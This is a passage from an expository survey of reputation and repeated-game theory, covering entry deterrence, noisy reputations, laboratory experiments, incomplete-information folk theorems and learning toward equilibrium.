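Milgrom and Roberts let the incumbent's cost of fighting and the entrants' alternatives vary. Their entrants allow for a small chance that the incumbent follows a simple rule, always fighting or always sharing. The equilibrium is unique among those in which every player acts rationally at every point. As this chance shrinks to zero, so does the probability of seeing a fight, but the probability that a fight would deter entry does not.

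Kreps and Wilson credit Milgrom with the observation that the threat can be believable even if every entrant knows that the incumbent is weak, as long as they are unsure whether the others know it. The incumbent may then fight to keep up its reputation among the others, and each entrant stays out because it expects this. Backward induction requires common knowledge of the payoffs, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on.

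An entrant with its own reputation to build is much harder to scare off than a series of entrants that each play once. Kreps and Wilson consider a single entrant that can enter repeatedly and may also be strong, meaning that it prefers to enter even if it is fought. Each side then fights to convince the other that it is strong, as in a game of chicken. In a continuous-time version with the payoffs used here, a 1 per cent chance that the incumbent is strong offsets a 10 per cent chance that the entrant is, and a weak incumbent expects to earn nothing. If the entrant's chance of being strong is 5 per cent, the weak incumbent expects half of what it would earn without competition.

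*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) applies the idea to cooperation. If Ann and Bob know which round is the last and are sure of each other's payoffs, they defect throughout. Suppose instead that Bob thinks Ann may be a type that can only play tit-for-tat. If he cooperates until she first defects, he risks losing 1 once, but he gains 1 in every remaining round if she is that type. With a 1 per cent chance of that and n rounds left, this is worth at least 0.01n − 1 to him. Ann avoids defecting first, because that would reveal that she is an ordinary player and end cooperation.

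The paper proves that the number of rounds in which anyone defects is limited, however long the game is. In any sequential equilibrium that no other improves on for both players, nobody defects while more than 1 + (2a − 4b + 2p)/p rounds remain, where a is the payoff from defecting alone, b the payoff from cooperating alone and p the chance that Ann plays tit-for-tat. If a is 2, b is −1 and p is 1 per cent, the limit is 803 rounds. The true number may be much smaller. For example, if Bob is certain that Ann plays tit-for-tat, he should defect only in the last round, but the formula allows defection in about the last ten.

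### Which equilibria the doubt selects

When the entry game is repeated forever and there is no doubt about types, a patient incumbent's average payoff can be almost anything from 0 to 2. Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, showed that a small doubt removes most of this range. They consider a patient player who meets a series of opponents, each of whom plays only once. If there is some chance that the patient player is committed to the best pure strategy to commit to, the player's payoff in every Nash equilibrium is at least close to what that commitment would bring, which is called the Stackelberg payoff after the idea of moving first in the two-firm example.

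Counting entries proves this for the entry game. Suppose the incumbent fights every time, and there is a 1 per cent chance that it is a type that always does. A potential entrant comes in only if it thinks the chance of a fight is at most 1/2. Each time one comes in and is fought, the belief in the always-fight type at least doubles. After six such entries it is at least 64 per cent, so nobody else comes in. In the worst case all six come at the start, and the incumbent's average payoff is 3δ⁶ − 1, or 1.82 at δ = 0.99. A weak incumbent can get at least this much by always fighting, so no equilibrium can give it less.

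The argument does not use subgame perfection. The committed type fights after every entry, so a long record of fighting is on the equilibrium path, and Bayes' rule determines what entrants believe after it. The argument does require that opponents see the behavior. A borrower cannot earn a reputation for repaying if lenders expect default and never lend, and Fudenberg and Levine have to weaken their result for games of this kind. The game also has to last long enough, and *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) notes that in many settings this depends on what the short-lived opponents do. For example, an incumbent bankrupted by six price wars does not benefit from the reputation it built by fighting them.

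Much of the behavior remains undetermined even when the payoff is known. In the following example, a firm serves a new customer in each round. The payoffs come from *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2002), with the firm's listed first.

| | Customer buys premium | Customer buys basic |
|---|---|---|
| Firm takes care | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Firm cuts corners | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

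Cutting corners always gives the firm 1 more than taking care, so each player gets 1 in the only stage-game equilibrium. The firm would like to commit to taking care, which would give it 2. If it is patient, the chance that it might be committed guarantees it nearly that much. Li and Pei's *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games* (2021) derives how often the firm has to take care in equilibrium, which in this game can be anywhere from one third of the time to always. The one-third case is possible because a customer buys premium if care is at least as likely as not. In two thirds of the rounds, the firm can take care with probability 1/2 and sell premium, for an average of 2.5. In the rest it cuts corners and sells basic, for 1. Its average is 2, the same as if it had always taken care. In entry games, Li and Pei find that an incumbent with a reputation to build fights more when entrants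 get a small subsidy, but has no reason to fight when the subsidy is large.

If both players are patient, the choice of committed type can determine the payoffs almost entirely. Fudenberg and Maskin prove in their 1986 paper that any feasible, individually rational payoffs of the stage game are approximately the payoffs of a sequential equilibrium in a long but finite game in which the players are almost certainly normal. Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma each player has a small chance of being a "crazy" type. This type follows a repeating schedule in which both cooperate for three rounds and Bob alone defects in the fourth, and it defects forever once anyone departs from the schedule. Under the schedule, Ann averages 0.5 a round and Bob 1.25. A normal Ann follows it while enough rounds remain, because by departing she gains at most 1 and, if Bob is crazy, loses an average of 0.5 a round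 from then on. A crazy type with a schedule that favours Ann would produce the opposite division.

This simple kind of craziness works for any payoffs above those of a stage-game equilibrium. For the remaining payoffs, Fudenberg and Maskin use types that minmax a deviator for a fixed number of rounds, much like their credible punishments for games without doubt. Varying the type produces the same payoffs as the folk theorem for infinitely repeated games, so a small doubt narrows the prediction only if one can say which doubt is reasonable. Kreps and Wilson had suspected this, and wrote that "nothing in the theory of games" would help with that choice. Fudenberg and Maskin still see some use in the result, since one can argue for or against an equilibrium by asking how plausible its crazy type is.

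Fudenberg and Levine's bound avoids this problem because it holds whatever other types are possible, as long as the always-fight type has some probability. But the counting argument works only if opponents consider just the current round. A patient Bob who expects Ann to be tough may still resist her, because he expects to be rewarded later for resisting or punished for giving in.

### Reputations that wear off

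So far opponents have seen exactly what the reputation-builder did. Cripps and colleagues ask what happens if opponents see only noisy signals of it. Suppose a customer in the firm's game leaves a good review with probability 0.9 if the firm took care and 0.2 if it cut corners. Later customers see only the reviews and earlier customers' purchases.

If everyone is certain that the firm is normal, its best average equilibrium payoff is then 2 − 0.1/0.7, or about 1.86, however patient it is. If it might be a type that always takes care, a sufficiently patient firm gets nearly 2 in every equilibrium. Reputation can therefore benefit the firm at the start despite the noise, and here the firm does better than in any equilibrium where everyone is certain it is normal.

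But the reputation does not last. To see why, suppose first that play depends only on the customers' current belief about the firm. If a normal firm were certain to take care in some round, both types would act alike, so a bad review would not change anyone's belief and the firm would lose nothing by cutting corners. A normal firm must therefore cut corners with some probability in every round. This makes the reviews informative, and over time customers learn from them that the firm is normal.

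Cripps and colleagues prove the result for equilibria in general, provided that every signal is possible after every action and enough signals reveal how the firm behaves. If the committed strategy would not be an equilibrium strategy for a firm known to be normal, customers learn with probability one that a normal firm is normal. Their beliefs settle down, so a single review eventually has almost no effect on them. The firm can then occasionally cut corners with almost no loss, but doing so repeatedly reveals its type. In the long run, play becomes an equilibrium of the game without doubt about types, possibly one in which players coordinate through private signals. For any strict stage-game equilibrium, such as cutting corners and buying basic, there is an equilibrium in which play almost certainly ends up there for good, provided the firm knows the customers' beliefs.

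The loss of reputation is compatible with the payoff bound, which concerns the average calculated at the beginning, because the loss can come so late that discounting makes it count for little. With perfect observation, by contrast, a reputation can be permanent. A single lapse reveals the firm as normal and customers buy basic from then on, so a patient firm avoids the lapse. Cripps and colleagues conclude that a theory of lasting reputation needs some way to renew customers' doubt about the firm's type, for instance by letting the type change from time to time.

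### Reputation in the laboratory

Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, tested the theory with a lending game of eight rounds. In each round, a lender decides whether to lend and the borrower decides whether to repay. Most borrowers earned more by defaulting, but a small share earned more by repaying, and lenders knew the size of this share. In sequential equilibrium, even borrowers who earn more by defaulting repay in the early rounds, then default more and more often towards the end.

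After many repetitions, participants played roughly as the equilibrium predicts, but borrowers repaid more often and for longer. Camerer and Weigelt found that the extra repayment would be rational if lenders came to the laboratory with a "homemade" prior, a belief that there was an additional 17 per cent chance that a borrower would prefer to repay.

Neral and Ochs (1992), in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, obtained results similar to Camerer and Weigelt's with the same payoffs. When they changed the borrowers' payoffs, participants responded systematically, but in the opposite direction to the theory's prediction. Homemade priors could not explain this response, and the size of the priors Camerer and Weigelt had estimated did not fit the new data. A prior fitted after the fact to one set of payoffs is weak support for the theory if it does not fit when the payoffs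 change.

Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994) ran a similar test of the entry game itself in *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, with incumbents facing eight entrants in turn. Weak incumbents often fought the early entrants, even in sessions where the experimenters had included no strong incumbents. Participants therefore behaved as if reputation mattered without the doubt that the theory requires, unless they brought that doubt themselves. The data also contradicted several specific predictions of Kreps and Wilson's model.

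Tingley and Walter (2011), in *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building*, compared games with four and eight entrants, using the same payoffs in both. A weak incumbent got 300 points if the entrant stayed out, 160 for accommodating and 70 for fighting, and entrants knew that one incumbent in three was strong. Participants at Princeton played one version four times. In theory, the first three entrants in the longer game should stay out because weak incumbents would be certain to fight them. About 36 per cent of entrants should enter at each stage of the shorter game.

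More than 80 per cent of first entrants came in when the incumbent faced four entrants, and about as many did when it faced eight. Most weak incumbents gave in to the first entrant, and those facing eight entrants did so more often than those facing four, the reverse of the prediction. Reputation worked later on, as entrants who had never seen the incumbent give in mostly stayed out from the third round, even in the four-entrant game. Weak incumbents then kept fighting until the second-last round, longer than was worthwhile. Jung and colleagues had also seen this. Of their inexperienced weak incumbents who had not yet given in, half fought in the seventh of eight rounds.

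In a one-round control game, weak incumbents fought only 8 per cent of the time, so participants were not fighting for its own sake. Much of the early accommodation came from a group who gave in every time, some of whom explained that a payoff of 160 is more than 70. Practice helped somewhat, but after four repetitions about half of the weak incumbents with eight entrants still gave in to the first. Participants may have kept fighting too long because that mistake loses them less than giving in too early.

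Incumbents chose their reply before they knew whether the entrant had come in, as in the sealed-letter version of the entry game, where subgame perfection does not rule out an empty threat. To test whether this mattered, Tingley and Walter ran a one-shot follow-up in which some incumbents moved only after seeing an entry, and they found virtually no difference.

In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller found that the four-author model predicted behavior well. Tingley and Walter cite another experiment, by Russell Cooper and colleagues, in which a reputation for tit-for-tat explained relatively little of participants' behavior. Its results suggested combining reputation with altruism and limits on reasoning.

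## Punishing an opponent whose payoffs are unknown

In the reputation models, the player with private information makes the threats. An uninformed player who has to make them faces a new difficulty, because a punishment that hurts one type of opponent may suit another.

### One punishment for every type

Suppose Bob chooses L or R in every round. Ann is one of two types, and only she knows which. The left type earns 1 when Bob plays L and 0 when he plays R, and the right type earns the reverse. If Bob knew Ann's type, he could hold her to 0 by always playing the action she dislikes, so each type has a minmax payoff of 0.

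Bob cannot hold both of Ann's possible types to 0. In every round one type earns 1 and the other 0, so their average payoffs add up to 1 however he mixes L and R. If he plays L in 30 per cent of rounds, for example, the left type averages 0.3 and the right type 0.7. Watching Ann does not help him, because both types can behave in the same way. Any threat he makes must therefore leave the two types with payoffs that sum to at least 1.

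The general condition follows from a theorem that David Blackwell published in 1956. Cripps and Thomas (2000), in *Some Asymptotic Results in Discounted Repeated Games of One-Sided Incomplete Information*, state it for this setting. Let xₖ be the payoff to which Bob wants to hold type k. Give each type a weight qₖ, with the weights adding up to 1, and imagine a single player whose payoff is the weighted average of the types' payoffs. Let a(q) be this imaginary player's minmax payoff in the stage game. Bob can hold every type to her xₖ in the long run if and only if

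Σ qₖxₖ ≥ a(q) for every choice of weights q.

Game theorists then call the set of payoffs at or below these targets approachable. In the example, let q be the weight on the left type. L gives the imaginary player q and R gives 1 − q, so Bob can hold that player to the smaller of the two. With equal weights, the condition requires the two targets to sum to at least 1. With all the weight on one type, it requires that type's target to be at least 0. Other weights add no requirements.

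To see why the condition is necessary, suppose it fails for some weights q. Whatever her type, Ann can always play the action (possibly randomised) that guarantees the imaginary player a(q). The weighted average of the types' payoffs is then above Σ qₖxₖ, so at least one type gets more than her target.

The condition is also sufficient, because Bob sees Ann's actions and can work out the average payoff each type would have earned from them so far. When some averages exceed their targets, he weights those types by the size of the excess and plays the action that holds the imaginary player to a(q). With targets of 0.3 and 0.7, he plays R whenever the left type's average is above 0.3 and L whenever the right type's is above 0.7. With discounting, he can get as close to the targets as he likes if the players are patient enough.

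A list of payoffs, one for each of Ann's types, is individually rational if it passes this test. Cripps and Thomas prove that her equilibrium payoffs must pass it at every discount factor.

This can weaken a threat considerably. Suppose Ann can also help Bob, which costs her 0.8 and gives him 1, and that Bob is otherwise indifferent between L and R. If he knew that she was the left type, he could play L, demand help in every round and threaten to play R forever if she refused. She would earn 0.2 per round by helping and 0 by refusing. If he does not know her type, the same demand would leave each type with 0.2, but no threat can hold both types that low, because their payoffs under any punishment sum to at least 1. If each type gets her favourite action in every round and helps in a share s of rounds, her payoff is 1 − 0.8s. The two types' payoffs then sum to at least 1 only if s is at most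 0.625, so Bob can get help in no more than 62.5 per cent of rounds.

Even if Bob asks Ann for her type, his punishment has to deter every type, because she can lie. Suppose he threatens to play R forever if she says "left" and then does not help. A right type could say "left", refuse to help and enjoy R forever.

### Full revelation without discounting

Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler introduced repeated games with incomplete information between 1966 and 1968. In much of this literature, players care only about their long-run average payoff. In 1985 Sergiu Hart characterized the Nash equilibrium payoffs of such games when only one player has private information. His result covers games in which the uninformed player does not know his own payoffs. In 1994 Shalev published a much simpler characterization for games in which that player does know them.

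Shalev's characterization uses a plan for each type of Ann, which gives the share of rounds in which each pair of actions occurs. A list of payoffs is a Nash equilibrium outcome if and only if plans exist that produce it and meet two conditions:

1. Individual rationality: the types' payoffs pass Blackwell's test, and Bob gets at least his minmax payoff under every type's plan.
2. Incentive compatibility: no type would earn more under another type's plan than under her own.

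Given such plans, Ann can reveal her type through her action in the first round, or through her actions in the first few rounds if she has more types than actions. These rounds do not affect her payoff, because it is a long-run average. The players then follow the plan for the type she has announced. She has no reason to lie, because no type prefers another type's plan. If she later abandons the plan, Bob uses Blackwell's strategy against her, and if he abandons it, she holds him to his minmax payoff.

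In the helping game, Ann's left type can signal by helping in the first round and her right type by not helping. Bob then plays the announced type's favourite action, and Ann helps in 62.5 per cent of rounds. Both types earn 0.5, whereas a type that imitated the other throughout would earn −0.5. If Ann stops helping, Bob plays L and R equally often, which also gives each type 0.5.

Bob must get at least his minmax payoff against every type, so expecting more from the right type cannot make up for getting less than that against the left type. Pęski (2008), in *Repeated games with incomplete information on one side*, explains why. If Bob's payoffs against the two types differ in the long run, the types must behave differently in infinitely many rounds, so he eventually learns which one he faces. From then on he can secure his minmax payoff, and without discounting, the earlier rounds do not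 matter.

In games where Bob's payoffs also depend on Ann's type, it is harder to show that an equilibrium exists. Simon, Spież and Toruńczyk proved in 1995 that one always does. *Games of Incomplete Information and Myopic Equilibria* (Simon, Spież and Toruńczyk, 2019) extends the result to games in which payoffs from the first few rounds also matter. Ann then has to balance what she gains early by using her information against what she loses by revealing it.

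### Why relative patience matters

With discounting, the rounds before Bob learns Ann's type do count. He may accept a low payoff for a long time if he expects a reward in the event that she is the other type. Cripps and Thomas show how much this matters with an example in which Ann chooses T or B and is either normal or stubborn.

| Ann's and Bob's actions | Normal Ann | Stubborn Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
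| T, L | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| T, R | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B, L | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, R | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Stubborn Ann always plays T, which gives her a payoff of 1 whatever Bob does. The minmax payoff is 3/4 for both Bob and normal Ann. If Bob is certain that Ann is normal, patient players can sustain any payoff for her from 3/4 to 3.

Now suppose that the players do not discount and there is a small chance that Ann is stubborn. The stubborn type always plays T, so Bob gets 3/4 only if he plays L in at least three quarters of the rounds. Normal Ann could imitate the stubborn type and earn at least 3 × 3/4, or 2.25. Her lowest equilibrium payoff therefore jumps from 0.75 to 2.25 if there is any chance that she is stubborn.

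Cripps and Thomas prove that nearly the same limits hold with discounting if Ann is patient enough relative to Bob. The argument resembles the one that counts entries in the reputation game. If Ann keeps playing as the stubborn type would, Bob can seriously mispredict her behavior in only a limited number of rounds. After that, he replies well enough to get his minmax payoff. The rounds Bob needs to learn how Ann plays have little effect on her payoff if she is very patient, but their number must be small relative to her patience, not just his.

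If the two players are equally patient, the bound of 2.25 no longer holds. Cripps and Thomas construct an equilibrium in which normal Ann gets only about 0.75, if she is normal with probability at least 3/4. The table shows the construction backwards, starting with how play ends. The payoffs are approximate and apply to very patient players.

| What is added in front of the later play | Normal Ann | Bob |
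|---|---|---|
| T, L forever (the end of the game) | 3 | 1 |
| A spell of T, R | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| A round in which Ann may reveal that she is normal | 2.25 | 1.25 |
| A spell of T, R | 1.35 | 0.75 |
| A round in which Ann may reveal that she is normal | 1.35 | 1.70 |
| A spell of T, R | 0.75 | 0.94 |

During a spell of T and R, both Bob and normal Ann get 0. Bob accepts this as long as his average payoff is at least 0.75, because Ann would hold him to that amount if he deviated. In each revealing round, normal Ann randomises so that Bob sees B half the time. If she plays B, he knows that she is normal, and they switch to an efficient equilibrium in which their payoffs sum to 4. She gets what she would have got by playing T, so she is willing to randomise, and Bob gets the rest. For example, he gets 1.75 if she plays B in the later of the two rounds. This possible reward raises his average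 payoff enough for him to accept another spell of T and R.

If Ann is stubborn, Bob averages only 0.25, far below his minmax payoff. He accepts this risk because he expects Ann to be normal and to reveal it. Without discounting, he would eventually learn that she is stubborn and refuse to continue.

Cripps and Thomas also prove a general result for equally patient players. They assume that some payoffs are strictly above the individually rational minimum, as they would be in this game if T and L gave stubborn Ann slightly more than 1. A sufficiently small doubt about Ann then removes almost none of the payoffs in the Nash folk theorem. The effect of a small doubt therefore depends on whether Ann becomes patient much faster than Bob or they become patient together.

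### What credibility adds

These results are about Nash equilibria, which could depend on threats that nobody would carry out. Pęski (2014), in *Repeated games with incomplete information and discounting*, shows when ruling out such threats makes no difference. In his model, any number of equally patient players know their own payoffs but not necessarily each other's. He proves that, under an assumption he calls an open thread, sequential equilibria can approximate every Nash equilibrium payoff as δ approaches 1, with players revealing information in only finitely many rounds.

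A thread describes what would happen if all players announced their types at the start. It assigns payoffs to every possible set of announcements, such that

1. the players could reach these payoffs in equilibrium if everyone knew that the announcements were true, and the payoffs of all possible types pass Blackwell's test; and
2. no type of any player gains by announcing a different type, whatever the others' types are.

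The thread is open if the payoffs meet these conditions with some slack. In the helping game, Bob can give each type of Ann 0.55 by playing her favourite action in 95 per cent of rounds and asking for help in half. The two payoffs sum to 1.1, slightly more than necessary. The slack lets players adjust rewards and punishments separately, as full dimensionality does when they know each other's payoffs.

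Every two-player game in which only one player has private information has a thread, and almost all have an open thread. The game with stubborn Ann is an exception because 1 is both the least and the most she can get. If T and L gave her 1.1, the game would have an open thread.

In one half of the proof, Pęski constructs credible equilibria by starting with payoffs that players can reach without revealing anything. He then adds earlier play, as in the table of spells and revealing rounds. Each addition is either a spell in which all types of a player act alike or a round in which types act differently but every type is indifferent between the actions. The payoffs have to remain individually rational at every step.

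Patient players can sustain all of these payoffs with credible punishments. When one player deviates, the others use Blackwell's strategy against that player for a fixed number of rounds. The punishers' later payoffs are adjusted for what they did during those rounds, so that every type of punisher is indifferent between all actions. Punishers therefore have no reason to shirk, and punishing reveals nothing about their own types.

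The other half of the proof shows that all Nash equilibrium payoffs lie close to those constructed in this way. It mixes the payoffs of any Nash equilibrium with those of the thread, in proportions of, say, 99 to 1. The players can act as the equilibrium prescribes in the current round and defer the thread's share, which then grows relative to the rest by a factor of 1/δ per round. With δ = 0.9, it makes up more than half of the remaining payoffs after 44 rounds. Once it makes up nearly all of them, everyone can reveal their type at once and the construction ends. The thread's initial share can be as small as we like, so the construction comes as close as we like to the original payoffs.

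Finitely many revealing rounds may not be enough. Beliefs settle down as players learn, but much could remain unrevealed after unlikely histories. In Hart's games without discounting, some equilibria have payoffs that no bounded number of revelations can approximate, and Pęski notes that no known algorithm finds all the equilibrium payoffs in those games.

Even in a small game, one or two revealing rounds may not be enough to reach every equilibrium payoff. In Pęski's example, a union bargains with a firm that is either normal or strong, and each side can play weak or tough. In some equilibria, which resemble a war of attrition, both sides play tough, and a normal firm gives in with a small probability each round until it has either given in or convinced the union that it is strong. The set of possible payoffs grows with every additional revealing round.

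As the strong firm's payoffs approach those of a commitment type that is always tough, all equilibrium payoffs approach those of the outcome in which the union always gives way. Reputation is therefore effective here even though the two sides are equally patient. A union that gives way to a tough firm gets its minmax payoff of 0, so it has no surplus to make up for a spell of low payoffs like those Bob accepted. Bob could get 1 against stubborn Ann, more than his minmax payoff of 3/4.

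If both the union and the firm may be strong, the game can lack a thread. Without an open thread, Pęski does not know whether sequential equilibria still approximate all Nash payoffs, or even whether his construction always yields any payoffs. He writes that his methods "do not allow us to form a hypothesis one way or the other". His result also requires players to know their own payoffs. If Ann's payoffs depended on what Bob knows, the right way to punish her could depend on his type, and punishing her could reveal it.

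### Threats that work whatever anyone believes

In two-player games, threads correspond closely to the belief-free equilibria that Hörner and Lovo (2009) define in *Belief-Free Equilibria in Games with Incomplete Information*. Strategies form a belief-free equilibrium if, for every combination of types, they would be subgame perfect in the game where everyone knew those types. This is an ex post equilibrium of the repeated game, so the players need not agree on a prior or update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Such equilibria also satisfy every restriction on off-path beliefs, including the intuitive criterion, because no threat depends on what the punisher believes.

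Hörner and Lovo illustrate the idea with a prisoner's dilemma in which only Ann knows which action is which. With the payoffs used earlier, mutual cooperation gives each player 1. In one state of the world, T means cooperate and B means defect, and in the other the meanings are reversed. If they play only once, Bob has no strategy that is optimal in both states, because he wants to defect but does not know which action is defection.

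Grim trigger no longer works against Ann, because an action that punishes her in one state rewards her in the other. Blackwell's condition is the same as in the game with the left and right types, so Bob can only punish Ann with payoffs that add up to at least 1 across the two states. He can hold her to 1/2 in each state, which deters her because cooperation gives her 1. Ann can therefore reveal the state at the start, and patient players can each get payoffs arbitrarily close to 1, whatever Bob believed beforehand.

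The general conditions are like Shalev's, but they must hold for every type of the opponent. Each player's payoffs must be individually rational, and no type may gain by imitating another, even if it knows the opponent's type. Hörner and Lovo prove that these conditions are necessary at every δ. The conditions are also sufficient when payoffs satisfy them strictly and players are patient enough. In some games with private information on both sides, no payoffs meet the conditions, so no belief-free equilibrium exists.

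Requiring equilibria to be robust to all beliefs can also rule out efficient outcomes. Pęski shows this with two firms that share a market and have either high or low costs. Suppose a high-cost firm would earn 8 as a monopolist producing its best quantity, but only 1 if it produced the quantity that is best for a low-cost firm. Efficiency requires the low-cost firm to serve the market if their costs differ, and the firms can take turns if their costs are the same. A high-cost firm that thinks its rival is equally likely to have high or low costs expects 2 from being honest (half of 8 with probability 1/2) and only 0.75 from claiming to have low costs. But if it knew its rival had low costs, it would get 0 by being honest and 0.5 by lying. The efficient agreement can therefore be a sequential equilibrium but not a belief-free one.

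### When nobody knows the state

Sometimes no player knows the payoffs at the start, and everyone has to learn them from experience. Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2010), in *Repeated Games Where the Payoffs and Monitoring Structure Are Unknown*, study players who see only public signals of each other's actions and know neither the payoffs nor how the signals depend on the actions. If the signals identify states and actions well enough, a folk theorem holds in ex post equilibria, with approximately the same payoffs as if the players had known everything from the start.

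Private signals make this harder. Suppose two firms enter a new market and do not know how profitable it is. Each sees the other's prices but only its own sales. A firm that thinks the market is good may still hesitate to charge a high price if it fears that its rival disagrees. It could also mislead its rival by charging a high price in a bad market. Sugaya and Yamamoto (2020), in *Common learning and cooperation in repeated games*, prove a folk theorem in ex post equilibria for such cases under three conditions:

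1. The set of feasible payoffs that are individually rational in every state has full dimension.
2. Under some pair of actions, each player's signals distinguish the states, even if the other player deviates.
3. The players' signals are correlated, so that one player's observations are informative about the other's.

The published proof covers two players and two states, and assumes that each player has at least as many actions as there are possible signals. Sugaya and Yamamoto prove a more general version in a working paper. They also argue that the conditions on signals are almost necessary. For instance, a player who can prevent an opponent from learning the state may be able to secure much more than the minmax payoff.

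The equilibrium divides the game into long blocks. In each block, for some number T, the players spend 2T rounds learning the state, one round reporting their conclusions through their actions, T² rounds acting on those conclusions, and a final 4T rounds reporting the signals behind them. With T = 100, a block lasts 10,601 rounds, and the players act on their conclusions in 94 per cent of them. They start learning from scratch in every block, so a mistake or a lie in one block has little effect on long-run payoffs.

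To keep the reports honest, each player chooses at the start of a block whether to reward or punish the other in each state. For example, a firm may plan to reward its rival if the market is good and punish it if the market is bad. Suppose the rival reports a good market, and the firm's own sales fit this report if the market is good but not if it is bad. The firm then becomes more likely to punish the rival in the next block, but only in a way that hurts the rival if the market is bad. This makes honest reporting optimal for the rival in both states, whatever it believes about the market.

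*Individual Learning and Cooperation in Noisy Repeated Games* (Yamamoto, 2012) finds robust equilibria in which two players learn the state privately and eventually get the payoffs of a belief-free equilibrium of the game with a known state. Sugaya and Yamamoto later note that such payoffs are generally inefficient because the players do not coordinate, which is why they include communication in their own equilibria.

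With three or more players, private observation can also make it unclear who deserves the punishment. In an example by Simon and colleagues, Ann learns that someone has broken an agreement, but not whether it was Bob or Carol. Each can blame the other. If punishing Carol benefits Bob, he may break the agreement himself and say that she did it.

Players may also know the current game but not which games they will play later. Carroll (2021), in *Dynamic Incentives in Incompletely Specified Environments*, requires strategies to be subgame perfect for every possible sequence of future games. In his example, a firm sells to a new buyer in each round, and they play one of two games. The table shows the firm's payoff from each outcome in which the buyer plays a best reply and, in brackets, what the firm could gain in that round by deviating.

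| Outcome | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm makes high quality, buyer pays for it | 4 (2) | 5 (1) |
| Stage-game equilibrium | 3 (0) | 4 (0) |
| Firm sabotages its own product, buyer buys the cheap version | −2 (2) | −3 (3) |

The firm can sustain high quality with the threat of one round of sabotage after any deviation, repeated if it refuses. In game 1, it gains 2 by deviating and loses 6 in the next round, so δ must be at least 1/3. In game 2, the largest gain is 3 and the loss is 8, so δ must be at least 3/8.

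If either game may come next, the firm could gain 3 by refusing to sabotage in game 2 and then lose only 6 in game 1, so the simple threat needs a δ of at least 1/2. If public draws decide when high quality resumes, a δ of 3/7 is enough. Below 3/7, no threat can sustain high quality, because a firm that expects game 1 in every later round can lose at most 4 per round by refusing. At δ = 0.4, therefore, the firm would make high quality if everyone knew which game would always come up, but not if they did not know.

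Carroll's requirement is strict, since an outcome that fails it can still be a subgame perfect equilibrium whatever probabilities the players assign to future games. But if players may also be averse to uncertainty that they cannot express as probabilities, then any outcome that fails the requirement is not an equilibrium for some preferences. In Carroll's analysis, a single worst punishment deters every deviation, as in Abreu's simple penal codes. This result requires that there be only one long-run player and that public random draws be available, and Carroll gives examples in which no such punishment exists when either condition is missing.

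## What players can learn about threats that are never carried out

Equilibrium analysis assumes that players already predict each other's strategies correctly, and the usual explanation is experience. In the models with private types, players also learn as they play, but mainly about the types. *Learning and Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) reviews the theory of what kinds of equilibrium could emerge from a long process of learning, adaptation or imitation. Threats are hard to learn about through any such process, because a threat that works doesn't have to be carried out.

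### Learning to predict the path of play

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved the best-known positive result in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993). Their players know their own payoffs but need not know anyone else's. Each player starts with a belief, a probability distribution over the opponent's possible strategies in the repeated game. The player chooses a best reply to this belief and updates the belief by Bayes' rule.

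The crucial assumption is that each player's beliefs are compatible with the truth, meaning that they give positive probability to every set of sequences of play that has positive probability under the players' actual strategies. Beliefs meet this condition if they put some positive probability, however small, on the opponent's actual strategy.

For two players, the argument has three steps:

1. Forecasts become accurate. Suppose Ann uses a strategy without randomisation, and Bob initially gives it a probability of 1 per cent. Whenever he gives her next action a probability of 0.9 or less and she takes it, Bayes' rule multiplies his probability for her true strategy by at least 1/0.9. That probability never falls and cannot exceed 1, so he can be this unsure of her next action at most 43 times.
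2. Strategies remain optimal. A best reply to the initial belief is also a best reply to the updated belief, after every history that the player thought possible.
3. A Nash equilibrium with almost the same play exists. Each player now replies optimally to a nearly correct forecast of what will happen, but may be wrong about what would happen after a deviation. Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, explains that one can repair this by changing the strategies at histories that play does not reach, so that they match the players' beliefs.

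Play therefore comes arbitrarily close to that of a Nash equilibrium over any finite number of rounds. But the equilibrium constructed in the third step may rely on threats that are not credible. If Bob cooperates because he expects Ann to punish him otherwise, Ann's strategy in that equilibrium punishes him if he doesn't cooperate, whether or not she would really have done so.

The entry game shows how an empty threat can survive. Suppose the same two firms play it forever, with a discount factor of 0.8 for the entrant and 0.2 for the incumbent. An incumbent with a discount factor below 1/3 does worse by fighting than by accommodating, even if a single fight keeps the entrant out for good, so this incumbent would accommodate any entry.

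The entrant does not know this. It thinks that the incumbent always fights with probability 0.9 and always accommodates with probability 0.1. If it enters once to find out, it loses 1/2 for one round in the first case and earns 1/2 in every round in the second. With δ as the entrant's discount factor, its expected average payoff is

0.1 × 1/2 − 0.9 × (1 − δ)/2,

which is −0.04 at δ = 0.8. The entrant stays out forever. Its belief gave the incumbent's true strategy a positive probability, and it correctly predicts that the incumbent will keep its market to itself. The outcome is that of a Nash equilibrium in which the incumbent always fights, but no subgame perfect equilibrium has this outcome.

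A more patient entrant would enter once to test the threat, which is worthwhile with these beliefs at any δ above 8/9. If the entrant is 99 per cent sure of a fight, δ has to be above 98/99. However patient the entrant is, a strong enough false belief can keep it out.

### Where compatible beliefs might come from

Nachbar objects to the assumption about beliefs, because no belief lets a player learn to predict every possible opponent. Whatever forecasting rule Bob uses, Ann could play left whenever the rule gives left a probability of at most 1/2, and right otherwise. His forecast would then be wrong by at least 1/2 in every round. Anyone who relies on Kalai and Lehrer's result therefore has to explain why the players' actual strategies are ones their opponents can learn to predict.

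Cautious players, who consider a wide range of plausible strategies possible, can still leave out the one their opponent uses. In matching pennies, Ann wins if the coins match and Bob wins if they differ. Suppose each thinks the other always plays heads, always plays tails or tosses a coin in every round, and gives all three possibilities some weight. One best reply for Ann is to see what Bob plays in the first round and play the same from then on. Bob's is to play the opposite of what Ann played first.

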